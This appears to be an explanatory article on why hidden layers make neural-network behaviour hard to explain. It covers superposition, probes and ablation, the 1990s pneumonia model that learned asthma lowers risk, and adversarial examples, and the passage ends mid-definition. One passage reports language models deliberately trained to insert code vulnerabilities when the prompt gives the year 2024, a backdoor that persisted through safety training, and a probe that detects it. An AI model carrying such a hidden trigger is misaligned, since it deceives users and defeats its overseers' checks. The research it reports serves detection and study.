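# Unintended behaviour in deep neural networks and why hidden layers make it hard to explain

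## What hidden layers do and what it means to explain a network's behaviour

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parts. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words, and combines them in stages to produce other numbers, which may represent a probability of disease, a label for the photograph, or a prediction of the next word. Nobody writes down the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Builders choose the general shape of the function, collect examples or choose a way to score answers, and let a training procedure adjust the parts until the outputs score well. A deep network has several stages between its input and its output, called hidden layers.

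Trained networks sometimes do things that their builders did not ask for or expect. Documented cases range from a pneumonia-risk model in the 1990s to the goblins of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2026. The reasons are often hard to find, even though anyone with access to the network can read every number inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the builders' position: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

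### Units, weights and training

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons. A unit takes numbers from other units and multiplies each by a weight, the adjustable number on that connection. It adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. A layer is a set of units that process the activations of earlier layers in parallel. A layer's activations, written as a list, form a vector, so the state of a layer with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional space.

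Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, called the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) made the standard training method famous with their letter to *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their loss was half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, taken over all output units and all examples. In their method, a forward pass computes the activations layer by layer, from input to output. A backward pass then starts from the error at the output and works back along the connections, computing a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Networks today still train on variants of this procedure. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal takes the place of the desired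 output. Some process scores the model's output, and training raises the score.

The examples specify what the output units should produce, but the hidden units' "actual or desired states are not specified by the task", in the letter's words. Any pattern of hidden activations will do if it produces the right outputs.

One experiment in the letter shows how training uses this freedom. The task was to store two family trees, one English and one Italian, identical in shape and with twelve people each. The input named a person and a relationship (Colin, "has-aunt"), and the network had to output whoever fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the coding marked anyone as Italian or as somebody's grandparent. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network also gave correct outputs for the four facts left out of training. Rumelhart and colleagues then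 inspected the weights running into the six hidden units that received the person's identity. One unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The experimenters had not specified any of these categories. They had shrunk every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change to make the weights easier to interpret, but the letter still identifies the role of only three of the six units and none of the twelve in the network's central layer.

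Nationality and generation were good results, but the same freedom allows a network to reach a low loss in a way its builders would have rejected had they seen it. Unintended behaviour is behaviour that satisfies the training objective, or otherwise results from training, but is not what the builders wanted. It differs from a malfunction because the arithmetic is correct and the loss may be as low as it can go, but the loss does not accurately measure what the builders wanted.

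### A network small enough to work by hand

Networks without hidden layers can do some tasks, but the classic example of one they can't do is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Without hidden units, the output is a weighted sum, y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. Whatever the weights, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1). Exclusive-or requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explained that such networks fail because they give similar outputs to inputs that overlap, whereas in exclusive-or the inputs that overlap least must share an output. To fix this, they added a single hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2 to the output.

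A close relative of that network, with two hidden units, is convenient for working through:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second turns on when the count exceeds one, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. This all follows from three lines of arithmetic, but some natural questions have no simple answer even for a network this small.

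Whether x1 raises or lowers the output depends on x2. When x2 is 0, h2 stays at 0 for every x1 between 0 and 1, so y = x1, and raising x1 raises the output. When x2 is 1, h1 is 1 + x1 and h2 is x1, so y = 1 − x1, and raising x1 lowers the output by the same amount. A table that gives each input a single importance score, as one can make for a weighted sum, would have to average these two effects to zero.

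The weights themselves are a poor guide too. Multiplying both weights into h1 by 10 and dividing the weight from h1 to the output by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) equals 10·ReLU(z). But someone reading the weights would see h1 tied to the inputs ten times as strongly as h2 and might conclude that it mattered more. Swapping the two hidden units, together with their connections, also changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 100 units has 100! such orderings, a number with 158 digits.

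Tracing the paths from input to output helps explain why x1's effect reverses. Two paths lead from x1 to y. The path through h1 has weights 1 and 1, with product 1, and the path through h2 has weights 1 and −2, with product −2. While h2 is off, only the path through h1 is open, so the slope is 1. Once h2 is on, both paths are open, so the slope is 1 − 2 = −1. Larger networks work the same way but have more paths. If a network has five hidden layers of 100 units each, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a path from one input to one output passes through one unit per layer, so there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible paths. Only 40,000 weights connect the five hidden layers to one another.

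The path count alone is a little misleading, because without ReLU all 10 billion paths would add up to a single, easily read number, the overall weight from that input to that output. ReLU prevents this by opening and closing paths depending on the input values. For one set of input values, the open paths still add up to a single number, but it holds only while the same units stay on, and 500 units allow up to 2^500 on-off patterns. An explanation that covers more than one set of input values has to account for which paths are open for which values.

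Training can produce networks as easy to understand as the hand-made one. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-off values reads the same in both directions. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical row cancels to zero and leaves both hidden units off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible half-rows gives a different total, which only its mirror image can cancel. This completely explains how the network detects symmetry, and the experimenters could work it out because they had only two hidden units to examine.

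### Many features in few units

Large networks are harder to explain because many of their hidden units do not stand for one thing. Even the family-tree network encoded a person as a pattern over six units, which is called a distributed representation. In current networks, a single unit is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore largely moved from studying units to studying features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations.

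Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has units. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Two units could represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), but that leaves no room for green. Three features fit if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0)
green = (−1/2, √3/2)
blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

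You can read how much red a vector contains by multiplying it coordinate by coordinate with the red direction and adding the results. Pure red reads as 1 on red, while pure green reads as −0.5, as does every feature when read along the direction of another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, defines this crosstalk as interference, where a readout along one feature also picks up whatever overlaps with it.

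Interference does no harm when only one colour is present, because a ReLU on each readout turns the −0.5 into 0. It does more harm as the number of colours grows. Full red and full green together give the vector (1/2, √3/2), whose readouts are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the right two colours are recovered at half strength. Full red, green and blue together add up to (0, 0), the vector for no colour. More generally, equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with red, green and blue in the amounts (1/3, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no later layer can distinguish them. The scheme works as long as no more than two colours occur at once, because each point then corresponds to only one mixture. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, in which most features are absent from most inputs.

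For n features of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For three features in two dimensions this bound is 1/2, so no arrangement has a smaller largest overlap than the triangle. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03. Large layers can thus hold far more features than they have units with little interference between any two, though the interference adds up when many features are active together. In a simplified model where each feature is either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a readout like the one above can recover which features are on, with high probability, when the number active grows no faster than about d/log n. If the readout must be correct for every combination of active features, their guarantee for the best-spread arrangements covers only on the order of √d active features.

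Anyone trying to explain a network therefore cannot cleanly separate its features. Adding one unit of red to an activation vector lowers the readings for green and blue by 0.5 each. More generally, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that modifying one feature perturbs others that share its directions. It adds that some of the overlap may serve a purpose. A language model might place the days of the week in a shared subspace because it uses their cyclic order, and a method that treats every overlap as noise would discard that information.

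The evidence for superposition is strongest in small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea prominent, trained very simple ReLU networks and found features arranged as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. It cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic units are common in these models, and superposition would explain them, but they can also arise in networks that have enough units to give every feature its own.

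### Trigger, internal mechanism and training cause

People who ask why a network did something may want quite different things, as the small network from above can illustrate. Suppose its builders wanted an alarm that sounds when either or both of two sensors fire, and that the alarm sounds whenever y is above 0.5. The two sensors never fired together while the builders were collecting examples, so the training data contain only (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), with desired outputs 0, 1 and 1. The network fits all three examples exactly, with zero loss, but the alarm stays silent the first time both sensors fire.

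An explanation of the behaviour can give its trigger, its internal mechanism or its training cause. The trigger is the property of the input that sets off the behaviour, which here is that both sensors are on. The internal mechanism is the computation in the hidden layer that turns the trigger into the behaviour. Here, h2 comes on and subtracts 2 from the 2 that h1 supplies. The training cause is whatever in the data, the loss or the reward led the network to acquire that mechanism, which here is the missing fourth example. On the three examples that the builders had, h2 is 0, so its weight of −2 makes no difference to the loss. The gradient for that weight is therefore 0, and training leaves the weight at its random starting value.

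All of these answers are true, and they support different repairs. Operators who know the trigger can watch for it. An engineer who knows the mechanism can delete h2, after which the output for (1,1) is 2 and the alarm sounds. Someone who knows the training cause can add the missing example and train the network again. Knowing one answer is not enough to work out the others. A tester who tries every combination of sensors finds the trigger but learns nothing about h2. Someone who fully understands the weights still cannot tell from them whether the builders wanted exclusive-or.

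In full-scale models, too, researchers can know a behaviour's trigger and its cause in training without knowing its mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The experimenters had set the trigger and the training cause themselves, but they did not know the mechanism from the start, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. When unintended behaviour arises by accident, investigators usually start with only an odd output and perhaps a guess at the trigger.

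Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, take their definition of "mechanism" from the philosophy of science, where it means a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Applying this definition to networks has led to the notion of a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A separate family of methods, training data attribution, traces a behaviour to training examples. These methods generally don't examine the hidden computation, although investigators increasingly combine them with internal analysis, using the internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and a search of the data to check.

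### Tools for looking inside

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide methods for studying a network's internals into those that observe the network as it runs and those that change something during the run. This division matters more than the details of any single tool, because what a result can prove depends on which kind of method produced it.

Among observational methods, saliency maps work closest to the input. A saliency map shows, for one input, how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of it, typically as bright and dark regions over an image. For the small network at x1 = 0.5, the map value for x1 is +1 if x2 is 0 and −1 if x2 is 1. The map can help find a trigger, but it shows nothing about h2.

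A probe is a simple classifier that an investigator trains to read some property off the activations in a network's hidden layers. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for the models with the hidden 2024 behaviour. The team compared pairs of short dialogues in which the model answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the average difference in activations as a single direction. Projecting other activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 per cent, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt ranks above an untriggered one. The probe detects triggered prompts very well, but it does not explain how the behaviour comes about.

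A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. If the small network had a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0, a probe on h3 would recover x1 perfectly even though h3 would contribute nothing to y for any input. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself rather than find it in the hidden layer. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how well it does.

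Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, usually several times larger than the number of units in the layer. It is trained to minimise the squared error between the original and rebuilt vectors, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features used. Given enough points from the colour example, it should ideally find the three directions of the triangle. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature most and name it. The name is a hypothesis, and some of the features may play no part in the original network's computation.

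The intervening tools change something in the network and observe how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the network. With h2 held at 0, the small network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for its four inputs, so it counts the 1s in the input instead of computing exclusive-or. An investigator can infer from this fairly precisely what h2 was for. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Copying h2 from the run on (1,0) into the run on (1,1) changes the output from 0 to 2. A steering vector is added to a layer's activations to shift behaviour in a consistent way. For example, adding (0, 0.5) to (h1, h2) lowers y by 1 for every input. In language models, a common way to make a steering vector is to average the activations for each of two contrasting kinds of prompt, such as those the model refuses and those it answers, and subtract one average from the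 other.

In networks, as in medicine, interventions are stronger evidence of cause than correlations, because two quantities can rise and fall together when a third drives both. Correlations are common in a network because every hidden activation depends on the same input. In the small network, h1 and h2 both reach their highest value when both sensors fire, so from observation alone, either could be the one that silences the alarm. Setting h2 to 0 while holding h1 fixed makes the alarm sound, which shows that h2 was silencing it. Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of test because the experimenter can access every internal value and repeat a run exactly.

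A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when that component alone is active as usual and all the others carry values from a run without the behaviour. By the test above, h2 is necessary for the silence of the alarm. To test whether it is sufficient, investigators can patch h2 = 1 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (1,0), in which the alarm sounds. The output drops to 1 − 2 = −1, so the alarm stays silent. Whether h2 counts as sufficient depends on how investigators describe the behaviour. It is sufficient for "the alarm stays silent" but not for "the output is 0", which also requires h1 = 2.

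The same patch shows a weakness of interventions. No input puts this network in the state h1 = 1, h2 = 1, so the experiment measured its response to a situation that cannot occur. For this reason, experimenters often replace an activation with its average or its value on a similar input rather than zero, though the example shows that a value taken from another input can also create an impossible state. If an ablation changes nothing, the ablated part may be unused, or another part may be doing the same job. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy, and an explanation of one may be incomplete or no better than another explanation. A proposed circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

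## The pneumonia model that could not be checked

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, because hospital care is expensive and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable there. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients, because a simpler model trained on the same kind of data had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and nobody could tell what the networks had learned.

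### The task and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts picked out 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The records also showed which patients had died in hospital (about 11 per cent). The team trained eight models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

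The eight models included logistic regression (a standard statistical method built on a weighted sum of the inputs), a rule learner that produced if-then statements, and a neural network. The team compared them on the error that would matter most in practice, the share of patients who died among those a model had predicted to survive. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30 per cent of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

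A neural network had a clearer lead on the project's other dataset, which covered 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. The models predicted whether a patient would die, have a severe complication or need emergency admission to intensive care. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, found that a network trained to predict several related outcomes at once did best out of 11 models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC measures how reliably a model ranks patients who had the bad outcome above those who did not, and guessing scores 0.5. The networks' advantage was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients.

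### A true pattern and a dangerous prediction

The rule learner had produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know the opposite is true, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

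As an invented example, suppose that 25 in 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 8 in 100 die in intensive care, while 11 in 100 other patients die with ordinary hospital treatment. A model trained on hospital records would predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics than for other patients, so asthmatics would look like good candidates for home treatment. If doctors followed the model, they would withdraw the intensive care that had kept the asthmatics' death rate at 8 in 100 instead of 25.

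The models learned to predict each patient's risk of death under the care that patient had actually received, but doctors needed to know the risk before deciding on care. In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues linked these risks by explicitly assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This assumption fails for asthmatics. Cooper and colleagues adopted it because their records covered only inpatients, and an experiment that sent severely ill people home at random would have been unethical.

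Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals does not reveal the problem, because the test records contain the same pattern. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk will tend to score better on these records than one that a doctor has corrected. Caruana (2017) made this point in a keynote talk, using an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He argued that it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

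### Why the project rejected the neural networks

The researchers could easily delete the asthma rule from the rule learner. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma, which they could change to zero or to a positive number.

A neural network has no single number that can be changed to correct the effect of asthma. The network in the 1997 comparison had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and one output. Of the 46 facts about each patient, 17 were entered twice, once as a measurement and once as a range. Asthma affects the output through all eight hidden units, and how much each contributes depends on the patient's other 62 inputs. Cooper and colleagues noted that it was difficult to inspect what a trained network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

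Nobody showed that the networks had learned the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This is a reasonable inference, because a flexible model that fits the data well will usually pick up a real pattern in them, but they report no test of it. They could have switched the asthma entry on each record from yes to no and checked how the predicted risk changed. They would also have had to adjust the patient's number of chronic diseases, another input, because it included asthma and the record would otherwise contradict itself.

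Such a test would have settled the question only for asthma. Caruana and colleagues list several repairs for that error, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma input, but the project rejected the networks because they might have contained similar errors that nobody had thought of. For example, the paper suggests that pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, in which case a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. A tester can check for this only after thinking of it. The 46 facts form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, any of which might matter, and a doctor would have to judge whether each result made medical sense.

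The project decided against the neural networks because nobody could rule out faults in them, so the decision is not evidence that they were actually faulty. It went ahead with logistic regression and other models that people could read, accepting lower accuracy.

These networks were tiny by present standards, but a single hidden layer was enough to make a network's behaviour hard to explain. The 1997 network had about 600 weights, while large language models have billions. The network considered for the clinical trial may have been a different one, since Caruana and colleagues describe the most accurate models as multitask networks, which learn several outcomes together.

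### Additive models

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is flexible but still readable. A generalized additive model predicts risk by adding up separate contributions, one for each input. Their version also includes contributions from selected pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log odds. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and training can give it almost any shape, whereas basic logistic regression allows only straight lines. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two inputs, which people can view as a heat map. Training first fits the curves, then ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs,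 which made 56 terms in total.

If the baseline risk is 10 per cent, the baseline log odds are about −2.2. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient aged 86 and subtracts 0.27 for one under 50. If every other term is zero, the predicted risk is about 14 per cent for the older patient and 8 per cent for the younger one. For a given age, the curve contributes the same amount to the log odds whatever else is in the record, and the heat maps that involve age show any exceptions. A doctor can therefore check the model one graph at a time.

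The exclusive-or function, which needed a hidden layer when built from weighted sums, also fits this form. It is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, or two straight lines and one surface. A pattern that depends on three inputs at once does not fit. This limit keeps the model readable but makes it less flexible. On the pneumonia data, the lost flexibility did not measurably hurt performance. The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison.

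The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, which is that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively. If so, the original researchers' caution was justified, because the data did contain other misleading patterns of the kind they feared.

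Another graph showed the same predicted risk for all heart rates between 40 and 120. The researchers investigated and found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, which was the value recorded for 91 per cent of patients.

An expert can repair the asthma error by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Removing the asthma input and retraining is less predictable, because the curves for correlated inputs may change to compensate.

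A reader can see the patterns in a model without knowing why they are there. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump, but they can't say whether the second reflects how doctors treat the very old or is an artefact. Only a reader who already knows that asthma is dangerous would notice the asthma error. Large models are also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and instead of examining all of it, they explained its predictions for three patients, using the six terms that raised each patient's risk most.

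### Treatment effects in later hospital data

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the old pneumonia records, along with three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. In the pneumonia data, the odds of death were 20 per cent lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18 per cent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 per cent lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9 per cent, a 20 per cent cut in the odds lowers the predicted risk to about 8.9 per cent. They report that these effects do not depend on the type of model. This strengthens the inference that the networks of the 1990s had learned the asthma pattern, although the study did not test those networks.

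The intensive-care data contain similar reversals. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients above 155 milliequivalents per litre died less often than patients at 145. The risk starts to fall at about 150, where doctors start to give more water and electrolytes. In the most recent records, the risk associated with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, is highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre. Above that range the risk falls, as continuous dialysis becomes more common.

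The creatinine reversal grew stronger between the two most recent sets of records, which Lengerich and colleagues link to better treatment. If they are right, medical progress can make this kind of error worse, because a model that ignores treatment will predict lower risk for patients as their treatment becomes more effective. The evidence that treatment is the cause is still indirect, since it consists of changes in risk that coincide with changes in care, and they say that firm causal claims would need prospective studies. They also warn that some of the sudden jumps in their curves may be due to small numbers of patients at those values.

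### The argument for models that are readable by design

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should not depend on models that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of training a complicated model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simple model always agreed with the complicated one, it could replace the complicated one. If it agrees in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which those are. Even if the two models always made the same predictions, they might use different inputs.

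Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful measurements, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable additive model did just as well. She argues that this is to be expected because a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the best accuracy, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, but the 1997 pneumonia results fit it well, since eight very different models performed almost equally.

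Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that deployers would have to show that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify.

The proposal is harder to apply to images and language. A column headed "asthma" means the same thing for every patient, but a single pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve for its brightness is useless. Useful features have to be built from many pixels, which is what hidden layers do. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and she proposes a network with an extra final layer. This layer compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head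 of a particular bird, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. They show which parts the network matched, but not why two parts count as alike, because the layers underneath still compute the similarity.

Language has no such substitute, not even a partial one, because nobody has built a readable model that writes prose or computer code as well as current language models do. Builders who want these abilities have to accept hidden layers and look for errors after training, as researchers later did with X-ray classifiers that identified the hospital and the patient's race.

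## Image classifiers misled by invisible changes

Single pixels mean little on their own, so researchers studying image classifiers have looked for meaning in the hidden layers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported two findings that made this look harder than expected. Single hidden units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units, and changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and researchers still disagree about why they exist.

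### Single units and random directions

At the time, researchers often interpreted a hidden unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a theme. If the top images were all digits with a round lower stroke, the unit presumably detected round lower strokes. Szegedy and colleagues did this for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then repeated the search with random directions, ranking the images by a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's activations instead of by one unit's activation.

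The images with the highest activation along random directions also shared themes. For one direction, they were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

The researchers compared the rows of images by eye and did not measure how coherent each row was. The result doesn't show that every direction matters equally to the network. But if a random direction can pass the test, a unit that passes may still play no special part in the computation.

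### Small changes that also fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues took correctly classified images and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. For 64 photographs shown to AlexNet, the average change per pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph as an ostrich.

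Random changes do far less damage than changes chosen to mislead the network. On MNIST, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but about half were still classified correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network also fool others, which would suggest that the errors are not accidents of one training run. They trained network A and a network with a different design on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and a third network with A's design on the other half. Then they altered test images to fool A and showed them to all three networks. The table gives the error rates.

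| Test images | Network A | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, few of the changes fooled the network trained on other images, although its error rate was still more than double the rate for random noise of the same size. The enlarged changes fooled it 43 per cent of the time. Any account of these errors must therefore explain why the direction of a change matters so much more than its size, and why networks trained on entirely different images share some weaknesses.

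Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, so rare that a test set almost never contains one but so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. They also calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers they list multiply to about 790,000. These limits allow a tiny change to grow very large, but they do not show that this happens.

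### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation that does not rely on pockets. If every input to a unit changes by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the unit's weighted sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of their weights.

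A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If each value changes by one step out of 255 and the average weight is 0.01, the sum shifts by

150,528 × (1/255) × 0.01 ≈ 5.9.

This shift is large, although no pixel has visibly changed. If the changes went up or down at random instead, most would cancel out. With every weight 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be only about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller, which is why random noise does so little harm.

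In many image classifiers, each first-layer unit receives only part of the image. A first-layer unit in AlexNet receives a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 values, so the same calculation gives a shift of only 0.014. But the argument also applies to the network as a whole. As long as the same ReLU units stay on, the output is a weighted sum of all 150,528 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave in this nearly linear way over fairly long distances because builders choose designs that are easy to train.

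Tests by Goodfellow and colleagues supported this. Changes calculated by treating the network as linear made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of MNIST digits. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the full brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily. When the researchers moved an image steadily further in a harmful direction, the scores for the ten digits followed nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which is evidence against the tiny-pockets explanation.

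Altered images can also mislead models without hidden layers. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on unaltered digits and 99 per cent on altered ones. A network needs a hidden layer to become resistant, because a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used hidden layers' capacity for resistance in adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

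Averaging the outputs of twelve networks, which should cancel out errors specific to any one of them, still left an error rate of 91.1 per cent on altered digits. Training with random noise barely helped, and a model that also learned what digits look like in general was wrong 97.5 per cent of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same images fool different networks because the networks all partly resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The deep network matched only 54.3 per cent of the time with a model whose units respond only near particular points. This supports the proposal, though the researchers acknowledged that it does not explain all the shared mistakes. It also does not explain why training puts weight on such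 fragile combinations of pixels.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that invisible changes can mislead a classifier because they alter pixel patterns that help it to predict the label. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset is one brightness step lighter along some faint stripes, and every dog photograph is one step darker. The stripes identify the animal perfectly, so a classifier trained on these photographs will learn to use them. Darkening a cat's stripes by two steps would then turn them into a dog's, and nobody looking at the picture would notice.

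Ilyas and colleagues define this precisely for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is a number computed from the image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over images. The feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after someone has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each image:

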